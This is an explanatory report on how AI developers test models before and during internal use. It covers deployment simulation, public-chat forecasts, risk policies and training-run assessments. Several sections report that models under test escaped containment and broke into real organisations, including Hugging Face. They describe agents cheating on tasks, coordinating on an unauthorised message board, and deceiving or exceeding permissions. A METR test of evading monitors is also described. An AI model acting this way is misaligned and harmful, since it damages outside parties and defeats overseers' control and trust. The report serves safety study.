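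Testers can improve their chance of finding serious harm by sampling more of the conversations in which it is likely, then adjusting the results for that choice. This works only if the old conversations include the kinds of requests that could lead the new model to cause harm. Criminals who found the previous model useless for a task may have stopped asking, and nobody could have asked it to use a tool it didn't have. Developers therefore still need red-teaming and tests of versions without safeguards, which can find severe harms that a random sample might miss.

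### Simulated tools

The simulation becomes harder when a model acts as well as writes. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task to read or change files, databases or websites. OpenAI can't easily recreate all these systems as they were during the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model use the live systems instead could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

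Williams and colleagues used another model to simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions in which OpenAI staff had used GPT-5.4, with GPT-5.5 taking the next turn. The simulating model could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only network services. The team then showed a judge a real continuation and a simulated one and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had none of these resources and 49.5% of the time when that model had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

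In a further check, GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often in simulation as it had in real use. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.5 would be worse in most categories, but the paper does not compare this prediction with the model's behaviour in real use. The original session is also a less useful guide when the new model takes a very different path, which is when new kinds of misbehaviour may be most likely.

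*Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes a different approach, which the digital bank Nubank used for its customer-service agents in Brazil. A simulator called Snowglobe generated both the customers and the tool responses. The simulated customer reacts to what the agent writes, so the test can cover a whole conversation. The agent decides which tools to use, but the simulator intercepts each call and returns a plausible answer, so no real card is cancelled or reissued.

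The team compared simulated and real conversations for four versions of an agent that handled card deliveries. The simulation ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the two in between. Its failure scores had a correlation of 0.74 with the real ones, compared with −0.09 for a simpler simulator built from ordinary prompts. Four versions are too few to establish much, since a random ranking would do at least as well one time in six. The simulated customers also used a median of 111 words per conversation, compared with 19 for real customers.

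Nubank used the simulation only to choose candidates for a live trial, so the simulation did not need to be exact. It tried 29 configurations of a later agent in more than 16,000 simulated conversations. One candidate, built on the open-weight model Qwen3.5, failed a test of looking up customers' information 35.2% of the time, compared with 2.4% for the model then in use. The team improved the candidate's instructions before any customer used it. In the live trial, the share of customers who finished without asking for a human rose by 8.8 percentage points, and satisfaction did not change significantly.

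These trials measured product quality, so they are only indirect evidence about safety. The simulation also left out the bank's real systems. Nubank's staff could see whether the agent requested the right action, but not whether those systems would carry it out correctly or what side effects would follow. An agent that would exploit a flaw in the real systems would look harmless in a simulation without that flaw.

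### Reliance on earlier releases

Deployment simulation lets a developer test a new model before launch, but it starts from the openings of people's conversations with an earlier model. A company that had never let anyone use a model would have no such conversations. The earlier use does not have to be commercial; OpenAI, for example, used coding sessions from its own staff. A developer can also use simulated customers, which Snowglobe can create from only a description of an agent and its tools, though Nubank still needed real conversations to check the simulation's accuracy.

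Checking a forecast also requires releasing the model. If a forecast of bad behaviour leads a developer to cancel a launch, nobody can find out whether the forecast was right. Published results on forecast accuracy will therefore come mostly from models that looked safe enough to sell.

Outside evaluators can't see a company's private conversations, but they may be able to use public ones instead. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to collect their conversations anonymously, and published a million of them as a dataset called WildChat. Williams and colleagues had three GPT-5-series models answer 100,000 of these conversations. Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models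 would do better, compared with 50% for guessing.

Predictions from earlier users' conversations are useful for rough comparisons, even with conversations two to three years old, but they are much less useful for agents. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), which covers five OpenAI models, errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely connected to work with tools. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations used in the study had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

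Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. Without it, the average error in the misalignment categories rose from 2.5× to 3.1× in the main study, a difference that may be due to chance. But Sheahan and Carroll found that the error roughly tripled for one category, concealing uncertainty.

Outsiders can use public conversations to compare companies, which they cannot do with private data. Sheahan and Carroll ran 15 models from four developers on 10,000 WildChat conversations and asked GPT-5.4 Thinking to flag any misaligned reply. For the 11 models that also had results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios, the two methods agreed on the order of 53 out of 55 pairs. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that the judge may have favoured OpenAI's models. They got nearly the same ranking with a different judge, but it was also an OpenAI model.

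Outside evaluators can use WildChat instead of a company's records, but only for ordinary chat. They still need access to the new model before its launch, and the dataset exists because people could use earlier models. Only OpenAI's private data could show how accurate WildChat was. Since its conversations came from ChatGPT, it is unclear whether WildChat works as well for other companies' models.

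The main study has the same weakness. Its authors all worked at OpenAI, which built the models, the graders and the simulation, and outsiders can't repeat the work without the private conversations. But the team registered its predictions, disclosed its mistakes and reported that it had failed to beat the previous model's rates, which makes the results more credible. An independent check would require someone outside the company to grade the same conversations.

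## Harm from models under test or in internal use

A developer simulates a launch to find problems before the real one, but this protects people only from harm that begins with the launch. A model can also cause harm earlier, while staff are training it, testing it or using it for their own work, and several models did so in 2026.

### METR's argument

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, compares AI models with cars, toys and medical devices. Manufacturers test these products before selling them because the main danger is to the customer. A car that never leaves the factory endangers few people. METR argued that a powerful AI model can harm outsiders while the developer still has it to itself, in three ways:

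- Theft: criminals or a hostile government could steal the weights, or the know-how to build a similar model.
- Internal misuse: employees could use the model to do harm, for ideological or practical reasons.
- The model's own actions: a model could pursue goals nobody gave it, for example by sabotaging research or copying its weights to outside computers. This could happen even during training.

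Theft differs from the other two because a developer can't end the risk by stopping training or withdrawing the model. Withdrawal prevents customers or staff from misusing the model, but the weights still exist and a thief can still take them.

METR also objected to secrecy, since people can't respond to a risk they don't know about. It pointed out that laboratories handling dangerous pathogens need strong security long before anyone uses the results. It wanted AI companies to test earlier, secure their weights, monitor internal use, and publish their policies for unreleased models.

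METR called testing before release probably necessary but insufficient by itself. It accepted that such tests can prevent many harms, including cybercrime by outside users and the spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction.

The article gave no real cases of a model causing harm inside a company. By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all confirmed such cases.

### The breach of Hugging Face

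In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well several models could exploit software flaws, using ExploitGym, a set of 898 capture-the-flag tasks. The results would help OpenAI decide which safeguards its products needed, so it ran the tests without those safeguards. Some of the agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the tasks.

A research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the damage. OpenAI (2026) said it had never intended to release this model. The case strongly supports METR's argument because a release gate would never have applied to the model.

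According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials and some private data. They also took over an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and later gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI said its customers' data was unaffected.

The tasks contributed to the problem. They included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board they used to work together. Most agents had already found the right flag by cheating. They kept attacking Hugging Face because they believed the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the extra attacks did not improve their scores.

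Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI's security staff received an alert on July 19 and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. Willison (2026) adds in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that they had already been revoked.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On July 4, the agents' activity caused an outage. The staff who handled it did not understand why the message board mattered, and OpenAI resumed the tests after repairs.

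OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs and restricted access to the research model once it understood what had happened. It also halted research-cluster work in which frontier models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a further two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by reward, for its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

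METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis of the agents' behaviour, but Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to examine only July 7 to 13. The missed warning in May and most of the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems fall outside those dates, so the public depends on OpenAI's account of them.

### Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that its models had broken into three real organisations across six of them. The models were attempting capture-the-flag exercises run by an outside company, Irregular. The models were told that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

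Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached several hundred rows of its data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry. The package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model broke into a third company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

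The earliest of these attacks happened in April, but Anthropic did not notice any of them until its review began on July 23. The first two victims it was able to reach had not noticed either. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on July 23. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and some of this training had not resumed by the end of August.

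The search had missed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems in January. Anthropic found it in August while collecting records for an independent investigation by METR. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. Under its agreement with Anthropic, METR can interview staff and examine records from outside the period of the incidents, a broader scope than it had at OpenAI.

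Anthropic initially described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, but changed its mind after further experiments. It restarted Mythos 5 from various points in its attack, with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but generally continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing its task.

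The revision matters because even if a developer closes one open connection, a reckless model may exploit the next mistake. Anthropic also admitted that it had no warning of misbehaviour this severe from its pre-release tests. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, although they may behave differently outside a simulation.

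### The Meta and Google cases

Meta's case also involved a cybersecurity test with Irregular. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, had broken into a company and changed its internal systems. Meta confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026). According to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), a configuration error gave the model internet access, as in Anthropic's case, whereas OpenAI's agents had found a way out themselves.

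Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May 2026, also during a test that Irregular ran. Google confirmed the attacks months later, according to an article quoted by Willison (2026). Neither Meta nor Google is known to have paused testing or training in response.

Irregular was involved in the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases, so they may have a common cause and are weaker evidence of a widespread problem than three unrelated failures would be. They do suggest that a developer's containment can fail when its contractors' containment is weak.

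All these incidents involved a model's own actions, the third danger on METR's list, so they don't provide evidence about theft or misuse by employees. They also occurred during tests, but METR had been at least as concerned about models that staff use for real work.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR had examined that danger a few months earlier in its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information, such as how staff used the models. METR wanted to know whether these models could start a "rogue deployment", a group of AI agents that run on their own without human knowledge or permission.

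METR studied what the agents could do, whether they would attempt something harmful and whether the company's monitoring would stop them. It ran benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, and collected real incidents, some of which the companies had reported to it privately. One of its researchers, David Rein, spent three weeks inside Anthropic as an embedded evaluator, playing the part of a hostile model. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the main conclusions:

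- Agents at the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a very small rogue deployment.
- They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down.
- More robust rogue deployments would become much more plausible within months.

Agents usually misbehaved to finish a task. On very hard problems, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to complete the work or appear to have completed it. METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power, except in artificial scenarios.

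Poor judgment held the agents back more than a lack of technical skill did. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling 16 good strategies for evading monitoring from 16 bad ones. Rein could disable or fool the monitors with modest effort, but METR thought he would have been caught almost immediately if his notes had also been visible.

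The events at OpenAI two months later broadly fit these conclusions. Its agents cooperated for weeks without the company understanding what they were doing, and they rebuilt their message board within days of the July repairs, although those repairs were not aimed at the board. OpenAI began stopping the runs the same day it investigated the agents.

METR believes that regular assessments of a whole company are a much more promising way to assess risks from misaligned models than tests of one model at its public launch. A launch test examines the model but not the permissions and monitoring that determine what it can do inside the company without being caught. METR planned to repeat the exercise later in 2026 with any willing company.

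A separate METR survey may help explain why people rely on these models. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and academics, how much AI tools had increased the value of their work. The median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR worded the question. These figures may be too high, since METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group and an earlier METR study found that people overestimated the time AI saved them. METR recruited participants mainly through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its own contacts, so the survey is only indirect evidence about work inside the leading AI companies.

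### Containment as a condition of testing

A test version that never goes on sale still needs containment, meaning measures that keep its actions inside the test. The need is greatest when evaluators remove safeguards to learn more. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when the models ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and supporting software. Anthropic found that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents. Both developers had left out protections to get a clearer result, and outsiders were harmed when the containment failed. Anthropic wrote that testing without these safeguards is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

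Even a rare failure matters when a developer runs many tests. Anthropic's first review found six harmful runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. A small spot check would probably miss failures this rare.

Evaluators who remove other protections can still keep a monitor that intervenes only when the model leaves its assigned target, since this shouldn't lower the model's score on the task. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents but had not extended this monitoring to the ExploitGym runs. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors with the incident in mind.

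Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to run the tests without internet access by default, and to verify this before each evaluation. It also asks testers to confirm that every task has a solution, since agents often look for targets elsewhere when a task is impossible. Under the same rules, prompts should give instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims that may be false. A monitor should watch each run and end it if the model acts outside the permitted limits.

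These precautions have drawbacks. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers, and says that tighter security has delayed its research. Isolation can also make a test less realistic. In one test, the AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online. Cutting off access would have prevented the harm, but evaluators would have learned less about how the model behaves online.

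Poor containment can also leave evaluators with less evidence. After the July incidents, Anthropic's outside testers could not run cybersecurity evaluations on its unreleased models until new precautions were in place.

The incidents also complicate METR's call for earlier testing. An earlier test can reveal a dangerous ability before staff start using the model widely, but testers then know less about what the model can do and may underestimate the containment it needs. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that earlier tests, tighter isolation and monitoring all help, but that it is hard to contain something much smarter than the people who built the container.

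### The wider reach of public release

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research wrote after the Hugging Face breach that external deployment was "no longer the important barrier for harm", because a capable misaligned model would already cause harm in training or internal tests. His argument is persuasive for harm that a model causes by itself, but much less so for misuse, because most criminals can only use models that someone has made available to them.

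SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes an attacker, probably motivated by money, who combined an AI coding chatbot with prepared instructions and compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. A similar criminal could have used OpenAI's research model only by stealing it or getting help from someone inside the company.

Release also exposes far more people to a model's faults. The known test incidents of 2026 directly affected perhaps a few dozen organisations and accounts, while a popular chatbot has many millions of users. Testing before release therefore remains the main chance to prevent large-scale misuse, as METR accepted in 2025.

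Internal models reach fewer people, but they can still be unsafe because they may have fewer safeguards and more access to the developer's systems. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI told reporters that internal models had not necessarily gone through much safety testing. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) also quotes him as saying that published evaluations may not have been representative of how companies actually used their models. He did not identify a particular case.

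Keeping a model off the market would offer little protection if its weights were stolen. The thief could misuse the model without the developer's filters or account checks, and could pass it on to others.

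## What makes an evaluation due

Models that can do harm before launch need an earlier deadline for evidence. The deadline can be a stage of training, a calendar date or the day staff begin to use the model. METR has also called for better forecasts of a model's abilities before training begins.

### Four triggers

An evaluation trigger is the event that makes evidence due. The table compares four of them.

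| Trigger | What the developer must produce | What it can stop | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | Test results for the model on offer, usually in a system card | The launch | It comes too late for harm during training or internal use |
| Stage of training | Evidence that it is safe to continue | The rest of the training run | A partly trained model may not show what the finished one can do |
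| Calendar date | A report on the models that exist on that date | Usually nothing | A new model can arrive just after a report |
| Start of internal use | An assessment of what the model could do with staff access | Use by staff | Outsiders can't see the date, and testing can turn into ordinary work |

Companies combine these triggers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares company policies, lists the typical times for evaluation as before deployment, during training and after deployment.

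A launch is the easiest trigger to enforce because it is public and the developer wants it to go ahead. But the blog post *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying a launch unless the developer also delays further development and its own use of the model. One of its examples is Anthropic's decision to keep Claude Mythos from the public for more than four months. During such a delay, staff can use the model to build its successor, and the public knows little about either.

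OpenAI used a stage of training as a trigger for evaluation in August 2026, when it held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it did smaller training runs and evaluations to see how the model behaved and whether the safeguards worked. Such evidence comes early enough to prevent harm during the large run, but it is based on less training, and some abilities may appear only at full scale.

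Testers can rush to meet a calendar date just as they can to meet a launch date. Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, called for evaluations every three months. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that the company finished one round three days late because its teams were improving their elicitation. The company then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. It had found that testing every three months came at the expense of more thorough tests and better methods.

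A check before internal use can be too short to find problems that develop slowly. OpenAI reported that its long-running model took an hour to find a flaw in its test environment that let it publish its results. A half-hour test would have missed this.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic relied more on a regular schedule in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks that took effect on February 24, 2026. Under the policy, updated to version 3.4 in July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report explains how Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe, what the evidence shows about their abilities and behaviour, which protections are in place and how much risk remains. Anthropic must also explain whether it thinks the benefits justify that risk.

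Each report covers every model publicly available on its "coverage date", which can be up to 30 days before publication. It covers an internal model only if Anthropic has determined that the model could pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports, either from high-stakes misalignment or from automated research. High-stakes misalignment means that a model with wide access to sensitive systems could commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. An internal model that carries out large-scale research entirely by itself is always covered.

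Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with each new model, but a significantly more capable one can make a separate analysis due:

- When Anthropic releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis of the new model's risks.
- When it determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those models, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

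The 30-day rule is unusual because it can require public evidence about a model that nobody outside the company can use. But the 30 days start only when Anthropic determines that the model poses a significantly greater risk, and the policy sets no deadline for deciding that. Staff could use a model for two months before anyone made the decision.

The next Risk Report must also include a review of whether any decision since the last report to start using such a model internally still looks reasonable. This gives managers a reason to record their evidence when they make the decision, but it can't prevent harm that has already happened.

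A Risk Report does not automatically stop anything, however bad its findings. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide how to respond. They need explicit approval from the board and from Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, only when their case depends heavily on "marginal risk". This is the argument that a model adds little to the danger other companies' models already pose.

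### The end of the pause commitment

Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Since version 3.0, it has committed to delays in only two situations, both involving what it calls a highly capable model:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The commitment ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
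- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also counts if AI has dramatically sped up AI progress, which Anthropic defines as fitting two years of normal progress into one. For example, if developers normally triple both their computing power and their efficiency in a year, the combined improvement is 9×. Two years of that progress in one year would be 9 × 9, or 81×.

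The July update made this definition harder to meet. The model does not qualify if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down enough to keep overall progress steady. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If METR was comparing this with progress without AI's help, the result would not by itself meet the definition, because Anthropic also compares progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much.

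Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem. It argued that if one company paused to add protections while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose influence and the chance to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, had worked with METR on the original idea for such policies in 2023. He says he wanted them to push companies to build protections, give lawmakers practices to copy and help people agree about the risks, and that bringing about a voluntary pause was never the main goal.

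Karnofsky's main argument is about honesty. Under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to pause or slow down by itself. He felt great pressure to conclude that no model had crossed them, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable judgments. He expects staff to find it easier to report a high risk when there is no automatic penalty.

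Karnofsky also thinks the evidence will often be too unclear to justify a pause. In May 2025, Anthropic added stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, despite a large randomised trial, it had no compelling evidence that the risk was high either. He fears that a company that paused on such evidence would seem to be raising a false alarm.

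The old policy pushed Anthropic to improve its protections when the goal was within reach. Karnofsky credits it with making the company much better at resisting jailbreaks for the most dangerous requests. The next goals, which included protecting the weights from hostile governments, might have required a pause of years. Anthropic now publishes a separate roadmap of goals that it considers ambitious but achievable. Karnofsky concedes that these goals may not motivate staff as strongly as the threat of a pause.

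In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objects that the policy no longer has any gate before deployment: "You can just release things." Anthropic promises to make a strong argument for safety, but it also decides whether the argument is strong. He doubts that a company would ever fail to convince itself if a release were important enough. He also fears that Anthropic will stop maintaining the practical ability to pause.

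The two commitments to delay don't cover the case thezvi considers most likely, in which a strong competitor has worse safety measures. He expects Anthropic to carry on in that case. He wants the board, the trust, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer all to approve any substantial increase in capability.

He was less worried about the timing of the reports once he considered the extra analyses. Reports every three to six months would be too infrequent by themselves when new models arrive about every two months. He also agrees with Karnofsky that reports are more likely to be honest if they can't block a release.

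Karnofsky and thezvi disagree mainly about whether the old commitment would have held. Karnofsky believes that no leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy, in which case Anthropic gave up little. Anthropic has since shown that it can delay work without a binding rule. Besides postponing pre-training, it put off the full internal deployment of a model, The Straits Times reports. But with a commitment made in advance, outsiders would have known which findings should cause a delay and could have checked whether Anthropic kept its word.

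### OpenAI's safety cases for training

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it as an argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular setting, and traces the method to safety-critical industries. OpenAI has proposed using safety cases for training as well, where the central claim would concern what the model might do while still learning.

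On September 29, 2026, OpenAI published initial guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model can learn to cheat because cheating earns a reward. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three groups of measures:

- **Alignment training:** Developers clean up the training tasks, penalise models that exploit flaws in them, and track whether models recognise tests. OpenAI recommends set limits on test recognition that would block further progress. Automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, so that the model doesn't learn to hide things there.
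- **Containment:** Developers attack their own test environments with checkpoints from current training runs, then repair the weaknesses they find. They first analyse whether it is safe to use each checkpoint in this way.
- **Monitoring:** A live system looks for misaligned actions. A serious alert calls a member of staff and automatically pauses the run. Records go into storage that nobody can edit, so that an agent can't cover its tracks.

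A safety case for a run could combine these measures. For example, a developer might argue that the model is unlikely to attack outside systems, that the test environment would contain it if it tried, and that the monitor would stop it if it escaped. These claims aren't fully independent, because a model that learned to recognise tests might behave well in the alignment tests and also wait to act until the monitor was unlikely to detect it.

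OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Engineers usually know what an aircraft is designed to do, but each more capable model may develop abilities nobody planned. The guidelines also left out internal and external deployment. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi was unsure whether the guidelines would be enough but thought fully implementing them would put the industry far ahead of current practice.

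By November, OpenAI had extended the idea beyond training. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access and relies mainly on containment and monitoring during research. Once staff or customers use a model more widely, the company relies more on the model's own alignment, so the reviews need different evidence at each stage.

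OpenAI also built a "Control Room" to stop work between reviews. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, it can stop research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order. After a model in training gained limited internet access on September 20, OpenAI had halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) tied the deadline for safeguards to a model's capability level. A model that reached "High" needed sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that reached "Critical" also needed them during development. OpenAI was rewriting its rules in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

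*OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, criticises the framework's rule for ending a halt, which allowed OpenAI to resume once it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard it had never published. The post calls this condition circular and asks companies to publish their criteria before they decide whether a model has met them. The same objection applies to safety reviews between stages, because a company can hold every review on time without outsiders knowing what would have made a model fail.

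OpenAI has also suggested a trigger that several companies could share. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want companies to prove they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set capability limit. For the first limit, the evidence would focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

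OpenAI would set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to each piece of text that actually comes next, its perplexity over N pieces is:

exp[−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ]

A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations. Lower perplexity is better. Developers can measure it throughout training, so they could use it to tell when the model is approaching a limit.

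Perplexity is less suitable as a common standard. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that figures from different companies are hard to compare, and that it misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore make a model much more capable after it had passed under the limit. OpenAI calculated its published figures with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Altman and Brockman also left open who would enforce the limits.

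### Training-run assessments

Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to examine the training run itself. Its *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) defines a training-run assessment as a detailed study of the post-training that leads to a new model, including the checkpoints, data, rewards and the developer's response to warning signs.

Apollo is mainly concerned about scheming, in which a model pursues harmful goals while hiding its intentions or abilities from its developers. Apollo argues that a scheming model can pass a final test only if it is good at choosing when to misbehave and evaluators can't understand its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do in other situations. If either condition fails, evaluators can find robust evidence of the scheming.

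An earlier checkpoint might not meet both conditions. For example, halfway through training, a model might write that it is pleasing the graders to protect its own goals. Later training could remove such statements without removing the goals. Tests of the earlier checkpoint would then reveal a problem that tests of the final version would miss. Apollo thinks scheming is probably easier to detect during training, but is very uncertain about this.

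It proposes three kinds of assessment, which need different access:

| Assessment | What the outside evaluator examines | What it could reveal | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint evaluation | Saved copies of the model | A harmful tendency that appears and then disappears from view | Competitors could use large amounts of written reasoning to copy the model |
| Data inspection | Training examples, tasks and the model's attempts at them | Whether training rewarded scheming, and how | The evaluator learns valuable technical secrets |
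| Process review | A record of the changes staff made and why | Whether repeated repairs taught the model to hide a problem | Nobody knows how much repair is too much |

The process review deals with repeated retraining in response to warnings. Suppose staff see disturbing reasoning and respond by training the model on more pleasant examples. Doing this once may be sensible, but doing it after every warning may teach the model to write pleasant reasoning without changing the motives behind it. An evaluator who looked only at the final data might not notice, because each change seems reasonable.

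For checkpoint evaluations, Apollo suggests that developers start by running outside evaluators' tests themselves and returning the results. Direct access to the checkpoints would be more useful, since evaluators could follow up on surprising answers. Data inspections could begin with an old training run, or with the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently. The evaluator could work on the developer's computers, with limits on how much data can leave them.

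Apollo expects assessments not to delay releases, because they could run alongside training. At first, it would not tie assessments to the release schedule, because they would be useful mainly for developing the methods. Separating the two removes one of the developer's main objections, but also much of an evaluator's influence. If an assessment found a serious problem after the launch, the company would have to decide whether to withdraw a model that customers were already using.

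Apollo, which makes this argument, also intends to carry out these assessments. It acknowledges that nobody has yet seen a real schemer emerge, and that evaluators wouldn't know how to test for one correctly even with perfect access. Checkpoint evaluations need no new kind of access to training data, so developers could try them right away. There is much less evidence about whether data inspections and process reviews would work.

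### A waiting period before internal use

A waiting period keeps a model out of use for a fixed time, regardless of the first test results. For example, Anthropic waits two weeks before using a new model to help train its successor. The Straits Times reports that when chief executive Dario Amodei announced this wait on November 30, 2026, he recommended 60 to 90 days and said Anthropic might lengthen its own wait over time.

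Amodei wants to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better systems, which then help build even better ones. Suppose each model must wait 14 days before it starts building its successor. If building takes 60 days, each generation takes 74 days instead of 60, and progress slows by about a fifth. If better AI cuts building time to 10 days, each generation takes 24 days instead of 10, and progress slows by more than half. However fast the models become, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait allows at most four.

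The calculation assumes that each new model is needed to build the next one. A company could keep making progress with an older model during the wait, so the real effect would be smaller.

Anna Wang has proposed that a developer file a checkpoint's fingerprint with an outside auditor, then wait before using the model internally. The wait would be 10 days at first and might later be as long as 90. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code calculated from the file containing the weights, and any change to the weights almost certainly changes the code. The auditor could later confirm that a model was the one the developer had filed, without seeing the weights.

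The filing would make it clear when the clock starts, which Anthropic's 30-day rule for internal models does not. But a fingerprint doesn't show what the model can do. Unless the filing rule also required tests, a developer could wait out the clock and start using the model with no new evidence.

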